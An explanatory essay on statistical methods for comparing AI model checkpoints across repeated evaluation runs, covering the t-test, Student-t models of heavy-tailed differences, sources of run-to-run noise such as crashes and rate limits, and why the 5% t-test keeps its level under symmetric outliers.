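# Student-t and Gaussian methods for comparing AI model checkpoints when repeated evaluation runs contain outliers

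## What does it mean to say that one checkpoint scores higher than another?

A checkpoint is a version of an AI model saved at one point in its training or for one release. Developers compare two checkpoints by running both on the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scores vary a little from run to run, so careful developers repeat the comparison several times and check whether the average gap is larger than chance would explain. They usually use the t-test, which assumes that the gaps follow a bell-shaped Gaussian (or normal) distribution, in which a value far from all the others almost never occurs.

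An evaluation run can produce an outlier, for instance when a tool crashes halfway through. Statisticians have long handled outliers by replacing the Gaussian distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has a similar shape but gives extreme values more probability. No published study appears to apply this method to repeated runs of language-model checkpoints, so the case for it rests on statistical theory, worked arithmetic and measurements of how noisy evaluations are.

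### Runs and matched differences

A run is one complete pass of a checkpoint through a benchmark, and it gives one score. Language models usually pick each next piece of text at random according to a list of probabilities, so the same checkpoint may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. A random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines those picks. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centric models, is typical of careful current practice. It reports each score as the mean of three runs, along with the standard deviation, and the runs use the same prompts and settings but different seeds.

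To compare two checkpoints, an evaluator pairs their runs, with the same questions, prompts and settings in each pair, and subtracts the older checkpoint's score from the newer one's. The result is a matched difference, in percentage points. Subtraction cancels whatever the two runs have in common, which is mostly the difficulty of the questions. Using the same seed for both runs probably cancels much less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that fixing the seed only works on the exact same model. Two checkpoints assign different probabilities to the next piece of text, so the same random numbers soon lead them to different answers.

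### Three sources of variation

The choice of questions is one source of uncertainty. Wang gives the example of two deterministic models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If a model can answer half of all such questions, its number of correct answers varies across random sets of 100 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so a new set of equally good questions could easily reverse the order. Repeated runs cannot reveal this uncertainty, because rerunning the benchmark on the same questions would return 50 and 52 every time.

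A model's score also varies from run to run on the same questions. The variance of its score on a randomly chosen question equals the variance of its expected score across questions plus the average variance of its score when it answers the same question repeatedly. Averaging over more runs reduces only the second term. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured, based on three runs of one model with different seeds. It warns against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because they leave out the variation from sampling questions.

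Randomness in training also affects scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained the same Greek-language reasoning model three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The questions stayed fixed and the models always chose the most likely next token, so the spread came from training alone. The error usually quoted for a benchmark of that size, which comes from question sampling, is about ±3.4 points. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the effect of the starting seed from the effect of the order of the training documents. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had already found that data sampling, initialization and the choice of training settings all affect results markedly.

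Which of these sources matters depends on the claim. Training randomness doesn't affect a claim that one saved checkpoint beats another, because both files are fixed, but showing that a new training recipe is better requires several trained models per recipe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, or performance on all the similar questions that might have been in it. NIST, the US standards institute that published the paper, says in its summary, *New Report* (2026), that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A t-test on repeated runs of two checkpoints over one fixed set of questions can only show a difference in benchmark accuracy.

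### The t-test on five differences

Suppose an evaluator runs an older and a newer checkpoint five times each and gets these invented scores:

| Pair | Older | Newer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 72.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 70.1 | 72.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 72.1 | 1.1 |

The mean difference is 1.5 points. For the standard deviation s, subtract 1.5 from each difference, square the results, add them up (1.46), divide by n − 1 = 4 and take the square root, which gives s = 0.60. The standard error, s/√n, estimates how far the mean of five such differences typically strays from the true value. Here it is 0.60/√5 = 0.27. The test statistic is the mean measured in standard errors:

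t = mean / (s/√n) = 1.5 / 0.27 ≈ 5.55

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true difference were zero and all the test's other assumptions held. For t = 5.55 and five differences, it is about 0.005. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.776 standard errors, which gives 0.75 to 2.25 points. Most evaluators would call this a clear improvement.

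The multiplier is 2.776, rather than the 1.96 used for a Gaussian with a known standard deviation, because five differences give only a rough estimate of s. When s is too small by chance, t is too large, so extreme values are more common for t than for a Gaussian. W. S. Gosset, who published under the name "Student" in 1908, worked out how much more common. If the differences are independent draws from one Gaussian, t follows Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom exactly, even for tiny n; Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Student distribution* gives the derivation. With n = 5 there are 4 degrees of freedom, and 95% of that distribution lies within 2.776 of zero.

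### False positives, coverage, power and calibration

The false-positive rate is the share of comparisons between equally good checkpoints in which the test indicates a difference. An evaluator who reports a difference whenever p is at or below 0.05 will have a false-positive rate of 5% if the test's assumptions hold. The corresponding measure for intervals is coverage, the share that contain the true difference over many repetitions, which should be 95% for 95% intervals. Coverage describes the long run because any single interval either contains the true difference or doesn't.

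Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size. If the differences are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, much like those in the table, a t-test on five of them at the 0.05 cut-off has about 40% power against a true difference of 0.6 points and about 91% against one of 1.2 points. Noisier measurements require a much larger sample to detect the same difference. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training seeds, 90% power would require about 11 trained models per recipe for a 6.3-point effect and about 40 for a 3.2-point effect.

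A method is calibrated when its stated error rates match its actual ones. If we test five Gaussian differences using the Gaussian cutoff of 1.96 instead of the Student-t cutoff of 2.776, the stated false-positive rate is 5% but the actual rate is about 12%. A method can also be too conservative. A nominal 5% test that raises false alarms only 2% of the time usually has less power to detect a real difference.

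Even when a test is well calibrated at the 5% level, fewer than 95% of announced improvements may be real. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons, 80 involve checkpoints of equal quality and 20 involve a real improvement that the test has 40% power to detect. The test will flag about 4 of the 80, about 2 of them in favour of the newer checkpoint, and will detect about 8 of the 20 real improvements. About a fifth of the announced improvements are therefore false. Misreadings of test results are common even among people with training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants and found persistent confusion in every group, including the habit of treating a p-value as the probability of a hypothesis.

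*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) warns that a p-value tests all the assumptions behind it, not only the hypothesis of zero difference. In a Gaussian method, one of those assumptions is that the variation between runs is Gaussian, which outliers can violate. A p-value can therefore be small or large because that assumption is wrong.

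### Error bars from questions and error bars from runs

Error bars were still rare on language-model benchmarks when Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to compute them, and later work on evaluation noise builds on that account. It treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and makes five recommendations:

- Report a standard error with every score. With n separate questions marked right or wrong and a share p correct, it is √(p(1 − p)/n).
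- Where questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, use a formula that allows for the grouping. On the reading benchmark DROP this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.
- Reduce the randomness of answers by asking each question several times, or by using the model's answer probabilities directly where the format permits. If the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it.
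- Compare two models question by question, and compute the standard error from those paired differences.
- Work out the power beforehand. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 questions.

These standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent values with finite variance is close to Gaussian, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Hundreds or thousands of questions are usually enough for this approximation, but three or five runs are not, so a t-test on that few differences depends on the differences being nearly Gaussian.

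Each run's score is an average over hundreds of questions, so if errors on different questions are independent, the central limit theorem should make the scores approximately Gaussian even before they are subtracted. But a crashed tool or a misread answer format can spoil a large part of a run at once. Errors on those questions are then not independent, and the theorem no longer ensures that the scores are close to Gaussian.

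### Heavy tails

*Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of drawing answers from a language model on 600 grade-school mathematics problems. It compares methods rather than checkpoints, but the arithmetic is the same. Matched by seed, the five differences are 3.51, 1.68, 1.74, 1.68 and 1.69 points. Four of them lie within 0.06 points of each other, and the fifth is about twice as large. Their mean is 2.06, with a 95% interval from 1.05 to 3.07, and t is about 5.7, close to the value for the tidy invented data. The difference of 3.51 is more than 60 standard deviations from the mean of the other four, measured by their own spread, so a Gaussian fitted to those four would almost never produce it.

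A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values occur much more often than under a Gaussian with the same central spread. The Student-t family runs from very heavy tails to almost none. Its density, as in Distribution Explorer's *Student-t distribution*, has a centre μ, a scale σ and a tail parameter ν. Writing z = (y − μ)/σ for the distance of a value y from the centre in scale units, the density is proportional to

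(1 + z²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

Setting ν = 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, and the curve approaches the Gaussian as ν grows. The table compares three cases, with densities for σ = 1.

| | Gaussian | Student-t, ν = 3 | Cauchy (ν = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) | 2 / (π√3 (1 + z²/3)²) | 1 / (π(1 + z²)) |
| Chance of a value beyond 4 scale units, on either side | 0.006% (1 in 15,800) | 2.8% (1 in 36) | 15.6% (1 in 6) |
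| Chance of at least one such value among five | 0.03% | 13% | 57% |
| Mean | μ | μ | undefined |
| Standard deviation | σ | 1.73σ | undefined |

The gap exists because the Gaussian density falls much faster than the Cauchy density. Between 4 and 8 scale units from the centre, the Gaussian density drops by a factor of about 26 billion and the Cauchy by a factor of about 4.

A scale unit doesn't mean quite the same thing on each curve, so this comparison makes the Gaussian look slightly less prone to extreme values than it should, relative to the other curves. A fairer method is to rescale the curves so that the middle half of each has the same width. The chances of a value falling more than four half-widths from the centre are then 0.7%, 5.5% and 15.6%, which is still a large gap.

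The Cauchy distribution is an extreme case of heavy tails. It has no mean, and according to NIST's *Cauchy Distribution*, which also recommends Cauchy data for checking how sensitive a Gaussian test is to heavy tails, 1,000 data points estimate the mean no more accurately than one does. A Student-t distribution has a mean only when its degrees of freedom, ν, are above 1, and a finite variance only when ν is above 2.

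### Two uses of the name "Student-t"

Student's t-distribution has now come up in two roles that are easy to confuse. The t-test assumes that the differences are Gaussian and uses the distribution to describe the statistic t. The degrees of freedom are then n − 1, which depends only on the number of differences, whether or not any are outliers. A Student-t model uses the same family of distributions to describe the differences themselves, and the degrees of freedom, ν, measure how prone the differences are to extreme values.

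An ordinary t-test assumes Gaussian data, even though its multiplier comes from a Student-t table. The multiplier is 2.776 for five differences. For 100 differences it is about 1.98, almost the Gaussian value, even if the differences came from a distribution with ν = 3. Here "t-test" always means the test for Gaussian data, "Student-t model" means the model of heavy-tailed differences, and "tail parameter" means the ν of that model.

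## Do repeated evaluation runs really produce heavy tails?

Accuracy scores mostly don't have heavy tails, because averaging over many questions keeps them close to Gaussian. When outliers do occur, the cause is usually a fault that affects a large part of one run at once. Outliers are more common in measures with no upper limit, such as cost.

### The spread that independent failures can produce

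An accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, so its standard deviation from run to run can't exceed 50 points. Student-t distributions with ν of 2 or less, including the Cauchy, don't have a finite variance, so they can't literally describe accuracies or the differences between them.

A much tighter limit applies when questions fail independently. Let pᵢ be the chance that a checkpoint gets question i right in any one run. The variance of that right-or-wrong result is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the variances of independent results add up. The score is the sum of the results divided by the number of questions N, so

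Var(score) = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 0.25/N

because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. The standard deviation is therefore at most √(0.25/N), which is 2.2 points for 500 questions. Questions that the checkpoint nearly always gets right, or nearly always gets wrong, add almost nothing to the variance, so the true figure is usually lower.

Very large deviations are also rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent values, limits the chance of a score at least d from its expected value to 2e^(−2Nd²). With 500 questions, a deviation of 10 points or more happens in at most 1 run in 11,000, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. A run that far off is good evidence that the failures weren't independent.

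### Ten runs each of twelve coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation directly on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an AI agent tries to fix a reported software problem and automated tests check the fix. They ran three models in two scaffolds (the programs that let a model use tools) at two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks its next piece of text). They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration.

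Gaps of that size are a good reason to distrust a 2-point gain from a single run, but they aren't a sign of heavy tails. Ten draws from a Gaussian have an expected range of about 3.1 standard deviations, which is roughly 2.2 to 5.5 points for the standard deviations here (0.7 to 1.8 points).

The "ceiling" column below gives the largest standard deviation that independent failures can produce at a mean score of p, which is √(p(1 − p)/500). The last column gives the p-value of a Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a Gaussian.

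| Model, scaffold, temperature | Mean (%) | Standard deviation | Ceiling | Shapiro–Wilk p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 2.08 | 0.016 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent, 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.134 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, 1.0 | 34.4 | 1.5 | 2.12 | 0.996 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym, 0 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 0.383 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent, 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 2.15 | 0.190 |
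| Devstral-2, nano-agent, 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 2.15 | 0.893 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym, 0.2 | 34.9 | 1.5 | 2.13 | 0.733 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym, 0 | 35.4 | 1.7 | 2.14 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent, 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.7 | 1.66 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent, 0 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 1.66 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 1.91 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 1.86 | 0.830 |

All twelve standard deviations are below their ceilings, though the last row's comes close. With independent failures, a standard deviation would reach its ceiling only if all 500 tasks were equally hard, so the last configuration may vary a little more than independence allows (overdispersion). But a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so one close case is weak evidence of overdispersion.

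The scores are well behaved even though the agents' behaviour can differ widely between runs. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next token (piece of text), small numerical differences in the software and hardware cause runs to diverge. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two such runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task. The first 93 tokens were identical, then the wording of the reasoning differed slightly, and the agents went on to search different places. One put its fix in the wrong location and failed, while the other succeeded. However, this kind of divergence affects only one task, which is worth 0.2 points of the score. Each task starts afresh, so the effects average out over 500 tasks.

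The first row of the table is the exception. Its lowest run scored 28.8 and its highest 32.4, around a mean of 31.4. The low run is 2.6 sample standard deviations below the mean, close to the limit of 2.85 for ten runs. This limit exists because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation, so none of n values can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from their mean. We can calculate from the published figures that the other nine runs have a mean of 31.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. Measured against those nine runs, the low run is about seven standard deviations below the mean, though rounding means it could be anywhere from five to ten.

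This is one configuration out of twelve, though. If all twelve were exactly Gaussian, at least one would still get a p-value of 0.016 or lower about 18% of the time. The low run also solved only 14 or 15 fewer tasks than the others did on average, and with a ceiling of 2.08 points, a shortfall like that can happen by chance. Perhaps the low run was ordinary and the other nine happened to bunch together. Only one run in 120 looks suspicious, and the evidence that it is an outlier is weak.

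Scores on smaller benchmarks vary more for the same reason. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran a range of models and prompting strategies 30 times each on six tasks, with test sets of 50 to 109 questions. The standard deviation was 4 points or more in 19 combinations of a task with a model or strategy. Independent failures can produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points on 100 questions and 7.1 points on 50, so they can account for one of 4 points.

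### Faults that spoil much of a run

Outliers appear when something makes many questions fail together. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) documents such a case in a simulation where four language-model agents each run one company in a supply chain and decide every period how much to order. Each model made 288 decisions over six games. In the first round, 22 calls to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed because the answers hit a length limit, and 8 calls to GPT-6 Luna failed, mostly because the runner had exceeded the provider's limit of 20 requests a minute.

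The software treated each failed call as a decision to order nothing and logged it as a broken rule, so the scores didn't show that the model had never answered. Real violations were much rarer. After separating out the failed calls, Amar counted one each for DeepSeek and Luna in the second round. The two models' failed calls needed different fixes. Slowing down the requests nearly eliminated Luna's failures, but seven of DeepSeek's calls still failed with a limit three times as high, because the model used the whole allowance on hidden reasoning.

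Many evaluations deliberately score technical failures as wrong answers. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) limited each query to 120 seconds and counted timeouts and unrecoverable errors as incorrect, reasoning that users would experience them that way too. Under such a rule, an hour of slow responses from the model's provider could cause many otherwise correct answers to be scored as wrong in one run without affecting the next.

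An outage lowers the score more when the checkpoint is usually more accurate, because questions it would have failed anyway don't change its score. If an outage spoils 10% of the questions, a checkpoint that normally scores 60% loses about 6 points, or four standard deviations when the usual spread is 1.5 points. A checkpoint that normally scores 20% loses only about 2 points, so the bad run might go unnoticed.

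Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports measurements that fit this. Anthropic ran one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six levels of computing resources. Under the strictest limits, the system killed any task that briefly used too much memory, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the resources cut the errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. With no limits, errors fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 points higher than under the strictest limits. Part of that gain came from agents using approaches that needed more memory than the limits allowed. On SWE-bench, giving tasks five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

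A steady error rate like 5.8% doesn't create outliers, since it lowers every run's score by about the same amount. Outliers arise only when conditions change between runs. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they did not measure this.

Updates to a benchmark can have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but left the ranking of the agents nearly the same. If both runs of a matched pair use the same version, most of that shift cancels in the difference. If the update comes between the two runs, the difference could be off by as much as 12 points, which is larger than the effect most evaluators are looking for.

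Evaluators can make such faults rarer. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. The rate of outliers in language-model evaluations therefore depends on who runs them and on what equipment.

### Training seeds and neighbouring checkpoints

Training can go wrong too, which matters when the claim is about a training recipe. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set the model's starting weights and how the training text was grouped into batches. For each size, the paper standardized the final accuracies on four tasks and looked for models more than two standard deviations from the mean.

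This rule flagged two of the 50 runs as outliers, both at the largest model size. They were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error that training is supposed to reduce. The spikes make these outliers convincing. Two flagged runs alone wouldn't be surprising, because the rule would also flag about one in every 40 values from a Gaussian. The other 48 runs were highly consistent. That is a low failure rate, but the study stops at 410 million parameters and doesn't show how often much larger training runs fail.

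Scores also vary between neighbouring checkpoints of a single training run. *Signal and Noise* measures this variation over a whole run and over only the last few checkpoints, along with the effects of seed and data order. It defines noise as the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores relative to their mean, which requires no extra training. The amount of variation between checkpoints differs a lot by benchmark. In the paper's experiments with billion-parameter models, scores on HellaSwag changed little between checkpoints, while scores on ARC-Challenge changed much more.

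Repeated evaluation runs can establish which of two releases scores higher, because both files are fixed, but some of the gap may be due to the exact step at which the developers happened to save each model. This noise is easy to overlook. A standard deviation over a few checkpoints estimates its typical size but gives almost no information about its tails.

### Measures with no upper limit

The argument from bounded scores fails for measures with no upper limit, such as perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a perfect prediction scores 1. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) reexamined a comparison of about 150 models, each trained on one language. Most had perplexities between 110 and 140, but four were above 300.

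Three of those four models belonged to one of the two language groups being compared, which had 85 models and a mean of 143.6. The fourth belonged to the other group, which had 64 models and a mean of 132.6. If we take 125 as a typical value and count each of the four as 300, the three raise the first group's mean by about 6.2 points and the fourth raises the second group's mean by about 2.7. The four models would then account for just under a third of the 11-point gap between the means.

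Poelman and colleagues argue that large values undermine the t-test whether or not they are errors, because errors distort the test and genuine large values mean the data aren't Gaussian. I think that's somewhat too strong for groups of this size, where averaging gives the test some protection. The data also come from models of different languages rather than repeated runs of one model, so they illustrate how the measure behaves but not how often a rerun produces an outlier. Taking logarithms only partly helps. The distance from 125 to a perplexity of 300 is about six times the width of the 110-to-140 band on the original scale, and still nearly four times on the log scale.

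Ratios can be worse, because a denominator near zero makes the result very large. The ratio of two independent Gaussian variables centred on zero follows a Cauchy distribution, which is a Student-t with one degree of freedom, so dividing one well-behaved measurement by another can produce very heavy tails. One measure in ReasonBENCH divides a run's deviation by the mean score. For scores below 5%, it was about 100 times as large as an alternative that doesn't divide by the mean, while for higher scores the two were within a factor of about three. A "relative improvement" over an older checkpoint that scored close to zero has the same problem.

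MANGO Arena's main economic measure is also a ratio, the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Amar reran Luna's games with the same seeds and settings. For the supplier in one game, the ratio went from 8.0 to 134.2, although no call failed in either run. The cascades don't average out as they do on SWE-Bench-Verified, because each game is a single chain in which an early order affects every later one, and there were only three games per condition.

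Cost is harder to judge. When Potatmitis and colleagues compared models, cost deviated from its mean by an average of 58% to 125% of that mean, depending on the model. When they compared prompting strategies on a fixed model, the average deviation was only 1% to 10%. The figures from the model comparison are very imprecise (the interval for the 125% runs from 12% to 290%). Most evaluations also limit output length, which caps the cost of a run, so cost can be strongly skewed but isn't unbounded.

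### A simple model of occasional bad runs

All this suggests a mixture: most runs are nearly Gaussian, and now and then one goes badly wrong. The contaminated Gaussian is the simplest version. Suppose that 95% of runs come from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and 5% come from a Gaussian with the same centre and ten times the spread. The overall variance is

0.95 × σ² + 0.05 × (10σ)² = 5.95σ²

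The rare bad runs contribute 84% of the variance. The standard deviation across all runs is 2.4 times that of the good runs alone, so it describes neither kind of run well.

This mixture has a finite variance, as an accuracy must, but over the range that matters in practice it is similar to a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution. About 1 run in 29 falls more than 4σ from the centre, close to the 1 in 36 beyond 4 scale units for a Student-t with ν = 3. A Student-t model can therefore be a useful approximation for accuracies even though it can't be exactly true. The mixture is less realistic in making bad runs equally likely to be too high or too low, because a crash can only lower a score.

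Matched differences are more likely to be affected by outliers than single runs are, because a bad run on either side distorts the difference. Five pairs use ten runs, so if 5% of runs are bad, 40% of five-pair comparisons contain at least one bad run.

### What five or ten runs reveal about the tails

The other 60% of comparisons contain no bad run and look clean. If an evaluator sees no bad run in ten, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit). After five clean runs the limit is 45%, and getting it down to 5% takes 59 clean runs. Student-t heavy tails are also hard to spot, because ten draws from a distribution with ν = 3 include no value more than 4 scale units from the center about 75% of the time.

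Formal checks don't solve this problem. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that a Shapiro–Wilk test on ten runs has little power, so the eleven configurations that passed may not be Gaussian. The common rule of discarding any run more than three standard deviations from the mean can't exclude anything here, because a run can be at most 2.85 standard deviations from the mean when there are ten runs, and 1.79 when there are five.

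Pooling runs from different configurations helps if we assume that they have the same rate of bad runs. If the 28.8 is the only bad run among Bjarnason and colleagues' 120, the upper limit on that rate is about 4%, so the 5% in the mixture above is probably pessimistic for a carefully run coding benchmark. ReasonBENCH describes even its 30 runs per configuration as enough only for "moderate-tail analysis". If an evaluator has only five differences, any value of ν fitted to them will depend mostly on what the evaluator assumed beforehand.

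## What does the t-test get wrong when outliers are equally likely in both directions?

A few runs give little information about the tails, so most evaluators will probably run a t-test anyway. If outliers are equally likely to favour either checkpoint, the test mainly loses power, because one extreme run can hide an improvement that shows up in all the others. It rarely leads to a false claim of improvement. The usual 5% test keeps its false-positive rate at or below 5% even for Cauchy data.

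### One bad run among eight

Suppose eight matched pairs of runs give these invented differences, in percentage points:

1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 0.7, −6.0

Seven pairs favour the newer checkpoint by about a point, and the eighth favours the older one by six. The mean is 0.20 and the standard error is 0.89, so t = 0.22. With the multiplier for eight differences, 2.365, the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 2.3. Without the last pair, the mean is 1.09, the standard error is 0.11 and t = 9.5. (Dropping a run because of its score is bad practice. The point here is only to measure how much that run matters.)

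The outlier lowers the mean, but it reduces t more by making the standard error nearly eight times as large. Even if the mean had stayed at 1.09, a standard error of 0.89 would give a t of only 1.2. The table keeps the first seven differences fixed and varies the eighth.

| Eighth difference | Mean | Standard error | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.10 | 10.99 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 0.62 | 2.73 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 2.37 | 1.46 |
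| 100 | 13.45 | 12.36 | 1.09 |
| −6 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| −20 | −1.55 | 2.64 | −0.59 |
| −100 | −11.55 | 12.64 | −0.91 |

As the eighth difference grows in magnitude, t approaches 1 or −1. Suppose one of n differences is a number x so large in magnitude that the others hardly matter. The mean is then about x/n. The squared deviations add up to about x²(1 − 1/n), and dividing by n − 1 gives s² ≈ x²/n. The standard error s/√n is therefore about |x|/n, the same size as the mean, so t stays close to 1 or −1 however large x is.

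A t of 1 is never significant at the 5% level, so a large enough outlier always makes the result non-significant, even when the outlier favours the newer checkpoint. In this example, the test stops detecting the improvement if the eighth difference is below about −1.4 or above about 7.4. An outlier also lowered t, though less severely, in the comparison of two sampling methods on grade-school mathematics. The four ordinary differences alone give a t of about 118, but adding the fifth, which was twice as large and in the same direction, reduced it to 5.7.

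Gosset wrote in his 1908 paper that in non-normal samples a mean far from the true value tends to come with a large standard deviation, so that the two "tend to counteract each other" (quoted in *Student's t-Statistic under Unimodal Densities*, Hendriks, IJzerman-Boon and Klaassen, 2006). Jing, Shao and Zhou (2004), in *Saddlepoint approximation for Student's t-statistic with no moment conditions*, give the same explanation for why statisticians think of t as robust to outliers, although the mean is not.

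In *Bimodal t-ratios*, Fiorio, Hajivassiliou and Phillips (2010) simulated the t-statistic for independent Cauchy values and found two peaks in its distribution, at −1 and 1, for every sample size from 10 to 10,000. The peaks can persist when the Cauchy distribution is truncated at a fixed limit, so they don't require infinite variance and can occur with bounded scores too.

### Flipping the signs

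The limit explains why a single enormous outlier can't cause a false alarm. For outliers of any size, the argument depends on symmetry. Let R be the square of the sum of the differences divided by the sum of their squares. Some algebra turns the formula for t into

t² = (n − 1)R / (n − R)

R is always between 0 and n, and a larger R means a larger t². When one difference dominates, both R and t² are close to 1. For eight differences, the cut-off of 2.365 for |t| corresponds to R = 3.55. The eight differences above have an R of 1.6²/44.8 = 0.06.

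Suppose the checkpoints are equally good and the differences are independent and symmetric around zero. Then, even when we know the size of each difference, its sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of signs, and we can count how many give a significant result. Bradley Efron used this kind of symmetry argument to study the t-test in 1969.

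With the sizes in the example, the sum of squares is 44.8, so the sum has to exceed 12.6 in either direction to be significant. If all eight signs agree, the sum is 13.6. Flipping even the smallest difference, 0.7, reduces it to 12.2, so only two of the 256 sign combinations are significant, a false-positive rate of 0.8%. If we replace the 6.0 with an ordinary 1.1, 14 combinations are significant, or 5.5%. An outlier makes a false alarm much less likely because the test then requires almost perfect agreement among the signs.

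### Why the 5% test keeps its level

Benjamini (1983), in *Is the t test really conservative when the parent distribution is long-tailed?*, proved the long-held belief that the t-test is conservative for symmetric heavy-tailed data, but only for large enough critical values. He also gave examples of too many false positives at lower ones. His main theorem, as Hendriks and colleagues state it, requires a critical value of at least n − 1, where n is the number of differences. The 5% critical value meets that condition for up to four differences (3.18 against 3), but not for five (2.78 against 4) or eight (2.37 against 7).

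*Student's t-test for Gaussian scale mixtures* (Bakirov and Székely, 2005) closed the gap for Gaussian scale mixtures, the distributions that matter most here. To sample from one, we choose a standard deviation at random and then draw a Gaussian value with that standard deviation. The mixture of good and bad runs in the previous section is an example with two possible standard deviations. Student-t distributions are also Gaussian scale mixtures for every ν, including the Cauchy (ν = 1).

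*Student's t-test for scale mixture errors* (Székely, 2006) gives an upper bound on the t-test's false-positive rate. In its model, each difference is the true value plus an error, and each error is a scale times a standard Gaussian value. For any fixed set of scales, the errors are independent Gaussian values with unequal spreads, and the t-test has a definite false-positive rate. The overall rate is an average over all the sets that might occur, so it can't be higher than the rate for the worst set.

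Bakirov and Székely prove that in the worst set of scales, all the non-zero scales are equal, so k of the n errors have the same spread and the rest are exactly zero. The zeros add nothing to the sum or to the sum of squares, so R has the same distribution as it would for k Gaussian values, and its probabilities can be found from an ordinary Student-t table with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

For eight differences and the cut-off R = 3.55, the false-positive rate works out as follows:

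| Errors that are not zero (k) | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

The rate is zero for k up to 3 because R can't exceed k. The rate is highest at k = 8, where all the errors have the same spread and the data are Gaussian. Gaussian data are therefore the worst case, and any other scale mixture gives a false-positive rate of 5% or less. Székely shows that this holds whenever the cut-off for R is at least 3. At every sample size, the usual two-sided 5% test either meets that condition or can be shown by direct calculation to give the same result.

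A 95% t-interval likewise covers the centre of such a distribution at least 95% of the time. This holds even for Cauchy data, which have no mean, because the guarantee applies to the centre of symmetry.

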